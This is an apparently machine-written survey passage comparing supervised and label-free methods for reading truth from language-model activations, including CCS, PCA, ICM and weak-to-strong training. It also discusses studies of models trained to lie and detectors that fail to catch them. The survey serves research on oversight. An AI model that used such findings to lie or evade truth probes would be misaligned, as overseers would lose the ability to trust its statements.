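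A better method could therefore exist, but this result does not show that it would be label-free. Poulis and colleagues found the better direction by using labels on the five-city statements, and they did not test CCS or any other label-free probe. Their measurements suggest that such a probe might work poorly on these statements. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in the activations for plain city facts, but only about 1% for five-city lists, where the most prominent direction at right angles to it accounted for 43%. Methods that look for the most prominent feature would probably find something else first. Contrast pairs could reduce this problem, because subtracting one half from the other removes much of what the two halves have in common, but these figures do not show how prominent truth would be in the differences.

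The 0.82 is also hard to interpret because the probe could be relying on a feature that is specific to counting lists and merely correlates with truth there. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the harder statements in their data are also longer. They did not examine the models' answers, so it is unclear how well the models can count. The largest loss came when the list grew from two cities to three, with little further loss at four or five, which suggests that the need to count matters more than the length of the list.

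Probes fail in a different way on three-step equations. In a plot of the activations at the same layer, true and false equations with two or three operations were heavily mixed, even along the direction learned by a probe trained on those equations. The model may not have computed the answer, or may have stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Probes trained on two-step equations transferred only weakly to simple facts, but they reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement. Probes trained on simple facts still did not work on the longer counting tasks. The question also changed the truth directions, and for simple facts the directions with and without it were almost at right angles. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore lose accuracy when applied to a model that is answering questions,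 even if the statements are no harder.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Poulis and colleagues' largest model had 9 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much more capable systems. A 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. It compared four ways of detecting lies: two activation probes, a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. When the prompt led a model to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models.

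The study also used 13 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers had trained these models to lie and had checked from their written reasoning that they believed something other than what they stated. Both probes and the classifier based on output probabilities were much less accurate on these models. The judge averaged 82% accuracy across lies and honest answers. Part of its advantage came from the researchers' check, which favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. *Did You Lie?*, a summary of the same work, concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about whether a model is lying but may be useful alongside other tools.

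The results are only indirect evidence about truth probes because these detectors are meant to detect lies, not false statements in general. They suggest that greater capability can improve transfer between prompts without protecting a probe against changes in the model itself. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy Ying and colleagues saw when base models became assistants.

### What more varied labels can repair

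Failure on negated statements has turned out to be the easiest to fix. Labelled negations reveal features that match the truth only in statements without negation, such as the feature for closely associated words.

Training on varied data also fixes much of the failure on new tasks, but it works less reliably when the probe has to judge the model's own answers. For answers given to please a user, researchers can create labelled examples from questions with known answers, but only if they anticipate that situation. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible, and warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception.

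A linear probe cannot work where no direction in the model's activations separates true statements from false ones, as may be the case with heavily garbled text and long equations. Training on a wider variety of easy statements would not fix this, and neither would switching to a label-free method, but improving the model or the prompt might.

Failures are hardest to foresee when the model has the information but a probe trained on easy labels doesn't find it. Researchers could fix the failure on five-city lists by labelling some of them. For questions beyond human knowledge, they would have to find easier questions that the model handles in the same way. The counting results show how difficult that can be. Two-city and five-city statements look alike, and researchers could not have predicted the problem with the longer lists from the probe's nearly perfect score on the shorter ones. Poulis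 and colleagues discovered the failure because they had labels for the longer lists.

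## Whether human labels teach a probe truth or human belief

Most of the probes in those tests learned from labels with few mistakes. Labels contain more human error when the statements are harder or more contentious. Some errors are slips, such as misreading a sentence or pressing the wrong key. These affect true and false statements more or less at random, so they do little harm to a truth probe. But labellers may also share a mistaken belief, such as that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and then most of them get the same statements wrong. A probe trained on those labels can learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true.

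### Random slips

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of true and false statements, and labellers flip a share ε of the labels at random. The group labelled true then consists of a share 1 − ε of true statements and a share ε of false ones, and the group labelled false has the reverse mixture. The difference in means becomes

[(1 − ε)μ(true) + εμ(false)] − [(1 − ε)μ(false) + εμ(true)] = (1 − 2ε)[μ(true) − μ(false)]

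The errors shorten the vector but don't change its direction. With 10% of labels wrong, it keeps 80% of its length, and with 30% wrong it keeps 40%. The length doesn't affect how the probe classifies statements. But the chance variation between statements doesn't shrink along with the vector, so researchers need more labels to find the direction as precisely as they would with correct ones. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, they need roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, which is 1.6 times at 10% and about 6 times at 30%.

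*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a later OpenAI study, used linear probes to compare random and systematic errors in labels. The researchers recorded a model's activations on science questions and trained a "supervisor" probe that could use only some of the numbers in each activation. They then used the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes, to train a "student" probe that could use all the numbers and could therefore reproduce those mistakes. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than the labels were right. The researchers also trained a student on correct labels after flipping some at random so that the same share was wrong. That student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's answers, a student trained on them was about as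 accurate as the supervisor, because it averaged out the flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

To see the effect of shared mistakes, suppose the activation for each statement consists of two numbers. The truth coordinate t is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The human-belief coordinate b is +1 if people would believe the statement and −1 if not. Each coordinate is +1 for half the training statements, and the two differ on a fraction q of the statements.

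If all the labels are correct, the true statements have an average t of 1 and an average b of 1 − 2q. The false statements have the negatives of these averages, so the difference in means is (2, 2(1 − 2q)). If the labels follow belief instead, the two numbers swap. The probe's score for a statement is the first number times t plus the second times b.

| Share disputed (q) | Labels follow | Difference in means | Score if true and believed | Score if true but disbelieved |
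|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | truth | (2, 1.6) | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.1 | belief | (1.6, 2) | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | truth | (2, 0) | 2 | +2 |
| 1 | truth | (2, −2) | 0 | +4 |

When q = 0, the statements are easy and nobody gets them wrong. Every label is correct, but the probe still gives truth and belief equal weight, so a statement that is true but disbelieved scores exactly 0. Correct labels on easy statements therefore do not determine whether a probe tracks truth or belief, and adding more of them would not change the score.

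With q = 0.1, the labels on the disputed statements determine whether the probe learns truth or human belief. A probe trained on correct labels gives the true but disbelieved statement a score of +0.4, while one trained on labels that follow belief gives it −0.4. Each probe agrees perfectly with its own labels, so a held-out test with the same kind of labels would not show that the second probe had learned belief.

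Labellers may also get only a share r of the disputed statements right. The score is then 4q(2r − 1), which is positive only if r is more than half. This makes overall accuracy a poor guide to whether a set of labels is good enough. Suppose q is 0.1 and labellers get 30% of the disputed statements and all the others right. Then 93% of all labels are correct, but the score is −0.16. If instead 30% of all labels are wrong at random, only 70% are correct, but the score is +0.16.

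The example also suggests a remedy, which is to add correctly labelled statements that people commonly get wrong. A score of +0.4 is small next to 3.6, so the other variation in real activations could easily obscure it. Researchers can raise the score by choosing statements so that about half are disputed, which removes belief from the difference in means. Logistic regression needs fewer disputed statements. When the labels can be separated perfectly, it moves towards the direction that separates them with the widest margin, and in this noiseless example a single correctly labelled disputed statement makes that direction pure truth. Real data would require more than one, but perhaps not many.

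For every q below 0.5, t and b vary equally and tend to rise together, so the first principal component weights them equally and label-free PCA gives the true but disbelieved statement a score of 0. PCA therefore does better than a probe trained on labels that are mostly wrong about disputed statements, and worse than one trained on labels that are mostly right. If belief were the more salient feature, PCA would give it more weight than truth. These results apply only to models that have a human-belief feature.

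### Labels that fit two features equally well

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the case q = 0. It uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The prescribed answer therefore always matches the true value with allies and never matches it with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies gets identical labels for both. The prescribed answer plays the same part as b, although it is not a human belief.

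Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on the ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations, so they tracked the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but they were also trained on about twice as many examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the true value from the prescribed answer. The prompt also states the true value, so the probes may have detected a stored copy of it rather than anything like the model's judgement.

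Probes trained only on ally conversations did not always learn the prescribed answer. In two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the true value, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu also compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations under one version of the prompt. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. When the labels fit two features equally well, which one a probe learns depends on details of the model and the training data, and more testing on the same kind of data cannot show which one it learned.

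### Mistakes in real labels

A common way to clean labels is to have several people label each statement and discard those on which they disagree. This catches most random slips but keeps mistakes that the labellers share, so unanimity doesn't show that a label is correct. The claim that tomatoes are not a vegetable passed Marks and Tegmark's filter, although a cook could reasonably reject it. The labellers also unanimously rejected the claim that platypuses are not venomous, and there they were right, since male platypuses have venomous spurs.

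Automatic grading also produces systematic errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained its probes on stored labels that marked some correct answers as incorrect, along with every answer the grading program could not parse. Parsing depends on how the model formatted the answer, so a probe could reduce its training loss by detecting unusual formatting.

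*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a benchmark that lets researchers compare such errors. It has clean labels for whether a model's answer fits its source text, plus four faulty sets of labels. One set comes from a commercial language model used as a judge, which was right 74.9% of the time. Another reproduces the mistakes of a single annotator, a third substitutes labels from annotators who disagreed with the final verdict, and the last flips labels at random. Only the random flips are sure to contain no pattern a detector could learn.

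### Training on common misconceptions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) describes a widely used version with 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. Probes that Liu and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA did well there but barely better than chance on other datasets, even though TruthfulQA seems to offer the correctly labelled disputed cases that a probe needs. Updating the whole model on the same data gave similar results, with 80% accuracy on TruthfulQA and 57% elsewhere, so the poor results on other datasets probably come more from the training data than from the simplicity of linear probes.

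The last row of the table could explain the probes' near-chance accuracy on other datasets. If every wrong answer in a dataset is a popular misconception and every right answer contradicts one, q is 1 and the probe learns truth minus belief. It would then give a score of 0 to ordinary statements, where truth and belief agree, and guess at random. But the probes could also have learned something about how TruthfulQA words its true and false answers, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, misconceptions are more useful as training data when mixed with ordinary facts than alone.

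The model may also have learned the misconception. Liu and colleagues note that their data may contain noise where a model's knowledge differs from the facts. If a model represents "lightning never strikes the same place twice" as true, the correct label conflicts with the feature the probe is meant to find. Disputed statements help only if the model is more accurate about them than most people are, and researchers would have to check this separately, for instance by questioning the model in several ways.

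### Weak models as stand-ins for human labellers

The experiment with supervisor and student probes was a small part of Burns and colleagues' study of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system that knows more than they do. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, training the whole model rather than just a probe. To set the ceiling, they trained a third model, the same size as the second, on correct labels. They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR) using the weak supervisor as the baseline, whereas Hase and colleagues used the untrained model.

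The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and above 40% for some pairs closer in size. For predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, it was usually about 10%.

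The same pattern appeared with linear probes. In a test on images, a linear probe on a stronger vision model's activations was trained on labels from a small vision model that was 56.6% accurate. The probe reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels. Activations can therefore help a probe correct label errors that are not random.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned to reproduce the errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak required correct labels.

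Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that needs no labels. The term rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is good evidence that a label-free signal can help a model trained on faulty labels, but on some tasks the term had little effect or hurt performance, especially when the two models were similar in size.

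### Why people's mistakes may be easier to copy

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but those supervisors were small language models. The students had learned from human text, not from the output of small models, so their training gave them much more reason to represent human errors than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and the real problem, and say that it may make their results too optimistic.

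They tested an extreme version by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, such as "I think this is correct," so the student could match the supervisor's labels just by reading the prompt. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it. The label-free signal therefore did little once the supervisor's opinion was easy to find. A superhuman model would not have people's opinions written in its prompt, but it might predict them nearly as easily.

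A mathematical result supports the same conclusion. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves, under idealized conditions, that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the student fails to fit the supervisor's labels, so a student that can fit them perfectly has no guaranteed gain. In the two-coordinate example, a probe can fit belief-following labels perfectly because belief is one of the coordinates.

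Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend this to several supervisors. For linear learners with squared loss, a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression and adds that whatever the teacher cannot represent limits how well the student can do. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse small neural networks and find that, when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training and may get worse if training continues, which matches the OpenAI experiments.

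### Recent methods for learning from faulty labels

Since then, researchers have recovered much more of the gap. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small neural network to estimate from the weak model's activations whether its answer is right, much as a truth probe would. They trained it on correct labels from one exam benchmark, then used it to filter the weak model's answers on five others. One weak model got about 53% of test questions right, but 98% of the answers the filter kept were correct.

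In one comparison, a student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% without training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of a weak model's answers, 80.9% after training on the answers the filter kept, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. This supports the case for easy labels, because labels on one benchmark helped to remove errors on others. The filter worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Also, if the labels on the first benchmark had contained a shared misconception, the filter would probably have learned to keep answers that repeat it.

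A second recent project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, revived CCS. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of learning from a weak model's labels. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods on a dataset of preferences between chat replies and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, fits a CCS probe to the strong model's activations and chooses its sign by majority agreement with the weak labels. It then gives most weight to examples where the probe and the weak label agree. This is close to Christiano's suggestion to use a label-free probe to check labels.

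That result is encouraging for label-free methods, but it does not show how much CCS contributed, because the method also searched for consistent answers and combined 16 separately trained models. The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, so they could use scores based on correct labels to choose their methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The "correct" labels for the chat data are also judgements about which reply is better, so a PGR of 0.97 there shows only that the student recovered those judgements.

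### Labels from experts

Defenders of labels can reply that experts know where common belief is wrong. A physicist can label statements about lightning, a doctor statements about folk remedies, and a historian statements about popular legends. These are the correctly labelled disputed statements that the two-coordinate example requires, and a few hundred would be easy to collect. This is a good way to separate truth from the general public's beliefs, provided that the model also knows the facts.

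Expert labels stop helping where experts are wrong too. Let b now stand for what experts believe. Experts' sincere labels match b on every statement, so a true statement that experts reject scores −4q, where q is the share of the training statements that experts get wrong. This score is 0 if they get none wrong, and it is never positive, however many labels they supply. Marks and Tegmark mention what educated people believe as one of the notions their data cannot separate from truth.

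Asking more experts does not help if they share the mistake. Li and Cai show why with a substitution. If every supervisor's answer is the truth plus some error, adding any quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves all the answers unchanged. Disagreements among supervisors therefore reveal only the errors they do not share. In one of their examples, two worlds produce identical unlabelled data, but a given supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other, so no procedure can reliably distinguish the two without correct labels. A few correct labels can resolve this, and the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student's representation.

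Experts can provide some of those labels from the history of their own field. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and now know that a bacterium causes many of them. A probe that classifies such statements correctly has probably not learned the medical opinion of the 1970s, but it may have learned what experts believe today. Ruling that out requires labels from a source other than expert opinion, such as a proof checker or an event that settles a forecast.

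## How accurate the two kinds of method are on the same questions

Mistakes in human labels justify using a label-free method only if that method is itself accurate. Several teams have compared the two kinds of method on questions with known answers. Supervised probes were clearly more accurate in the early comparisons. Newer label-free methods are nearly as accurate as training on correct labels, but so are some very simple methods, which makes the result less impressive.

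### CCS against logistic regression

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings, common sense, and pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. Most of the questions call for a judgement about a text in the prompt rather than a fact about the world. They turned each dataset into questions with two possible answers and took 1,000 examples from each (500 from the smallest), using 60% for training and 40% for testing.

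"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with asking the model directly, which means taking the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so the researchers moved the cutoff until each answer came up half the time. This raised the average accuracy of asking from 62.8% to 67.2%. They also trained logistic regression on correct labels from the same dataset, as a ceiling.

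| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS beat asking by an average of four points across five models, but by less than two points when T5 is excluded. The researchers left a sixth model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, asking scored 90.5% and CCS 77.6%. However, CCS's accuracy varied less across different wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1 for asking.

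Logistic regression was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained a lot of information about the right answers that CCS did not extract. But logistic regression was trained on labels for the same kind of question it was tested on, and people would not have such labels for questions beyond their knowledge. The result shows how much labels help when they are available, but it is little evidence of how much labels on easier questions would help with questions people can't answer.

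Training on easy questions also seemed to help CCS, which uses no labels. When the researchers trained it only on Amazon product reviews, its average accuracy on the other datasets was 71.8%, slightly higher than when they trained it on each dataset separately. They suggest that right and wrong answers differ more sharply in a model's activations when the task is easy.

### Probes with random weights

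Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for the better of each probe's two signs, which can make a useless method look better than guessing. Suppose five probes with random weights are right on 30%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 65% of the test questions. Their average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If the researcher reverses the answers of any probe that scores below 50%, the scores become 70%, 55%, 50%, 60% and 65%, and the average rises to 60%.

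Roger measured how much this matters by testing untrained CCS probes, with their random starting weights. On UnifiedQA and GPT-J, these probes were surprisingly accurate, and CCS training improved on them, but not by much. These were again datasets on which supervised probes did very well, so random probes may do worse elsewhere. Still, a CCS accuracy of 71% should be compared with the accuracy of random probes under the same rule, not with 50%.

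Roger also checked whether trained CCS probes were consistent on new questions. Their loss on test questions was sometimes higher than 0.20, which is the total loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything (0.04 for consistency and 0.16 for confidence). The CCS probes often scored both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, but gave the correct half a higher score, so the averaged answer was correct. A CCS probe can therefore be accurate without the consistency it was trained for.

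### Models that make errors for Bob

Mallen and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the intended use, in which the supervised probe gets labels only for easy questions. They fine-tuned eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 models. These are the models that answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob".

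Bob's errors follow rules that a careless person might use. When his name is in the prompt, the model classifies a city as the capital of its region if it is the largest city there, or a review as positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. Other datasets cover science questions, who wrote which book, and several kinds of arithmetic. The researchers ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the numbers or the city's population, and called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

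In the main test, probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The training questions represent cases where people can check that the model's answer is right. The test questions represent cases where the model's answer is unreliable and people cannot check it.

They reported the results as the performance gap recovered (PGR), with their own floor and ceiling. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, scored against the correct answers to his hard questions. It averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions, and it averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, so

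PGR = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 76%

The published figure, from unrounded scores, is 75%.

| Probe | Training questions | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Easy, labelled | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Easy, labelled | 72% |
| Difference in means | Easy, labelled | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Easy, labelled | 68% |
| CCS | Easy, unlabelled | 54% |
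| PCA | Easy, unlabelled | 54% |
| PCA | All, unlabelled | 36% |
| CCS | All, unlabelled | 15% |

The fairest comparison for CCS is with logistic regression on contrast pairs, because both probes use the same activations. Labels on easy questions raised the PGR by 21 percentage points, or about 0.07 in AUROC, but logistic regression's lead varied a lot between datasets. CCS did about as well on reviews (93% against 92%) and better on subtraction (59% against 49%), but much worse at judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (35% against 86%).

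Probes trained on easy labels did not recover everything the models represented. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own questions had a PGR of 98%, so the models' activations reflected the right answer almost as clearly with Bob in the prompt as with Alice.

### What CCS gained from having no labels

A method that needs no labels can train on the hard questions themselves. Mallen and colleagues tested this by training CCS and PCA on all the questions, easy and hard, with both names, using labels only to choose the sign. The PGR of CCS fell from 54% to 15%, and that of PCA fell from 54% to 36%. If not needing labels were the main strength of these methods, the extra data should have helped.

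One likely reason is that the larger dataset contains more features for CCS to find. The model's answer and the correct answer are nearly always the same on Alice's questions but often differ on Bob's, where the answer the model is about to give is just as consistent under negation as the correct one.

Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. They saw the methods' main advantage as a bias towards context-independent features, which track the correct answer whichever name is in the prompt. A context-dependent feature tracks what the model is going to say, so it is right when the prompt names Alice and often wrong when it names Bob. Both kinds of feature fit the labels on Alice's questions, just as both fit the conversations with allies in Jayabahu's experiment. Supervised probes sometimes learned the context-dependent kind, especially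 in later layers, but CCS and PCA rarely did.

AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted AUROC on Bob's hard ones well for CCS and PCA probes, but much less well for supervised probes. That would help researchers who can check a probe only on easy questions. But CCS and PCA probes also scored fairly low on the easy questions, so the predicted performance on hard questions was often mediocre.

The harm from extra data also depends on the prompt. In a test on Mistral 7B, the researchers varied the wording of the questions but ended every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct. PCA had a PGR of 67% when trained on all the questions and 64% when trained on the easy ones, compared with 65% for logistic regression on contrast pairs. The difference in means on contrast pairs did better, at 78%. The test covered only one model, but it suggests that a label-free method may benefit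 from hard questions if the prompt makes clear that they are about truth.

Label-free probes did nearly as well as supervised ones at a different task, which was to flag unusual questions without giving the right answer. The researchers collected a probe's scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, learned which patterns of scores were normal, and flagged questions with unusual patterns. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95 using the best supervised probes, compared with 0.91 using PCA and 0.90 using CCS, which are both label-free.

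In a test on malicious computer commands, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS, a label-free method, did better than a probe trained on labelled number comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, CCS reached an AUROC of 0.75 when half its unlabelled training commands were malicious, compared with 0.67 for the number probe. In a small model, easy labels on a distant subject may therefore be a poor substitute for unlabelled examples of the real task, although the number probe did much better in the 70-billion-parameter model. CCS also had help that it would not usually have, because balancing the training set requires knowing which commands are malicious.

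### How ICM searches for labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reported much stronger results in 2025 with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which labels a set of examples and then either puts them in the model's prompt or fine-tunes the model on them. ICM does not train a truth probe, so its results are evidence about what can be done without labels, but only indirect evidence about reading answers from activations.

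ICM gives every possible set of labels a score:

U = α × P − I

P measures mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researchers hide one label, show the model all the other labelled examples, and record the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. They do this for every label and add up the results. If the model gives each of three labels a probability of 0.9, P is 3 × ln 0.9 = −0.32. If it gives each of them 0.6, P is −1.53. The first set scores higher because its labels share a pattern that the model can use to predict each one from the others.

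I is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem that are both labelled true. Without this term, the search could label every example "true", making the labels easy to predict but useless. The number α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

Trying every set of labels is impossible, because even 100 examples have 2^100 of them. ICM builds up a good set step by step:

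1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable after seeing the other labelled examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try all the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
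5. Return to step 2 until the search has labelled the whole set.

The temperature, T, starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At the start, the search accepts a change that lowers U by 5 about 61% of the time. After 1,000 steps, T is about 1.3 and the search accepts such a change only 2% of the time. Accepting some such changes early on keeps the search from getting stuck with its first random labels. In the experiments, the search took two to four steps per example on average.

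ICM also has less trouble than CCS with the sign ambiguity, because it uses what the model has learned about the words "True" and "False". The prompt ends with "I think this claim is", and the model completes it with one of those words. Reversing all the labels would leave them just as consistent, but the model would assign them a lower probability.

### ICM against correct labels and human labels

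The researchers tested ICM on three standard tasks: judging solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judging answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chat replies from the Alpaca dataset. Each task had about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. In a fourth task, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. They used Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest.

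| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

On the three tasks where this comparison includes correct labels, ICM's accuracy was within about one point of the accuracy achieved with those labels. CCS was far less accurate, even though the researchers reported results for its best layer and the better of its two possible signs. But extracting answers from a model that hasn't been adapted to the task, as CCS did, is harder than answering after fine-tuning.

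On Alpaca, ICM scored 2.5 points higher than a model that had learned from human labels. Each of those labels came from one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people, so ICM was better at predicting what most people would choose. That is useful, but the test cannot show that ICM is more accurate than people, because people's votes define the right answer.

The gender task goes further, because the correct answers come from what the writers said about themselves. The labels that people supplied for training were only 53.8% correct, barely better than chance, so they were an easy standard to beat. But ICM, without using any human labels, was right on 80% of the test pairs, while five people recruited for the study were right on about 60%.

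The researchers also checked whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well. They took correct labels, flipped some at random until the set was as inaccurate as ICM's, and put it in the model's prompt. ICM's labels gave substantially better results. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, even the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task better. This helps if that understanding is close to the truth, but if the model misunderstands the task, using these labels would reinforce the misunderstanding.

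ICM fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended concept. The researchers built a dataset of paired poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. People can convey an unusual preference like this one through labels, but a search for coherent labels cannot recover it. ICM in its original form also cannot handle long inputs, because it has to fit many labelled examples into one prompt.

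### An assistant trained without human labels

The same team used ICM to help train a chat assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Their version of ICM measured mutual predictability by fine-tuning on most of the data and relabelling the rest, which avoids the limit on input length. For each of 5,000 pairs of replies, it labelled which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest. The team trained a reward model on these labels to score replies, then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write replies that scored well. For comparison, they trained another assistant the same way using high-quality human labels.

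The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model graded both, so the result depends on how well that model grades.

The results for the reward models themselves were less favourable to ICM. Its reward model, trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs, was 6% more accurate than one trained on 512 human labels, but less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult sets of test questions, the reward model with 5,000 human labels was 66% accurate, while most of the others were close to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment with smaller models, Wen and colleagues found that ICM's reward model and assistant both beat their human-supervised counterparts. The stronger model in the later version gained more from good human labels, but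 the researchers expect label-free methods to lead again when models are far better than people at the task.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

ICM's results look less surprising next to those of simpler methods. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repeated ICM's experiments on the same datasets with several simpler methods. The simplest puts a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. On mathematics, misconceptions and chat replies, this alone closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones.

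Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but they help because the labelled examples show a base model the type of question and the expected reply format, "True" or "False". On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. Much of the gap that ICM closed therefore existed because the model had no example of the task, rather than because it had hidden knowledge that only a search could bring out.

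In mathematics, accuracy stopped rising at about 61% with four randomly labelled examples, but reached about 68% with 16 correctly labelled ones. To close this gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping: they let the model label some examples, put those labels in the next prompt and repeated the process. After each round, they also removed contradictions by trusting the model's most confident answer. Together, these steps closed 83% to 100% of the gap when the labels went into the prompt, and 91% to 99% when the researchers fine-tuned the model. The method does not calculate mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

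Bootstrapping also takes much less computation. At every step, ICM recalculates the probability of each label it has already assigned, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

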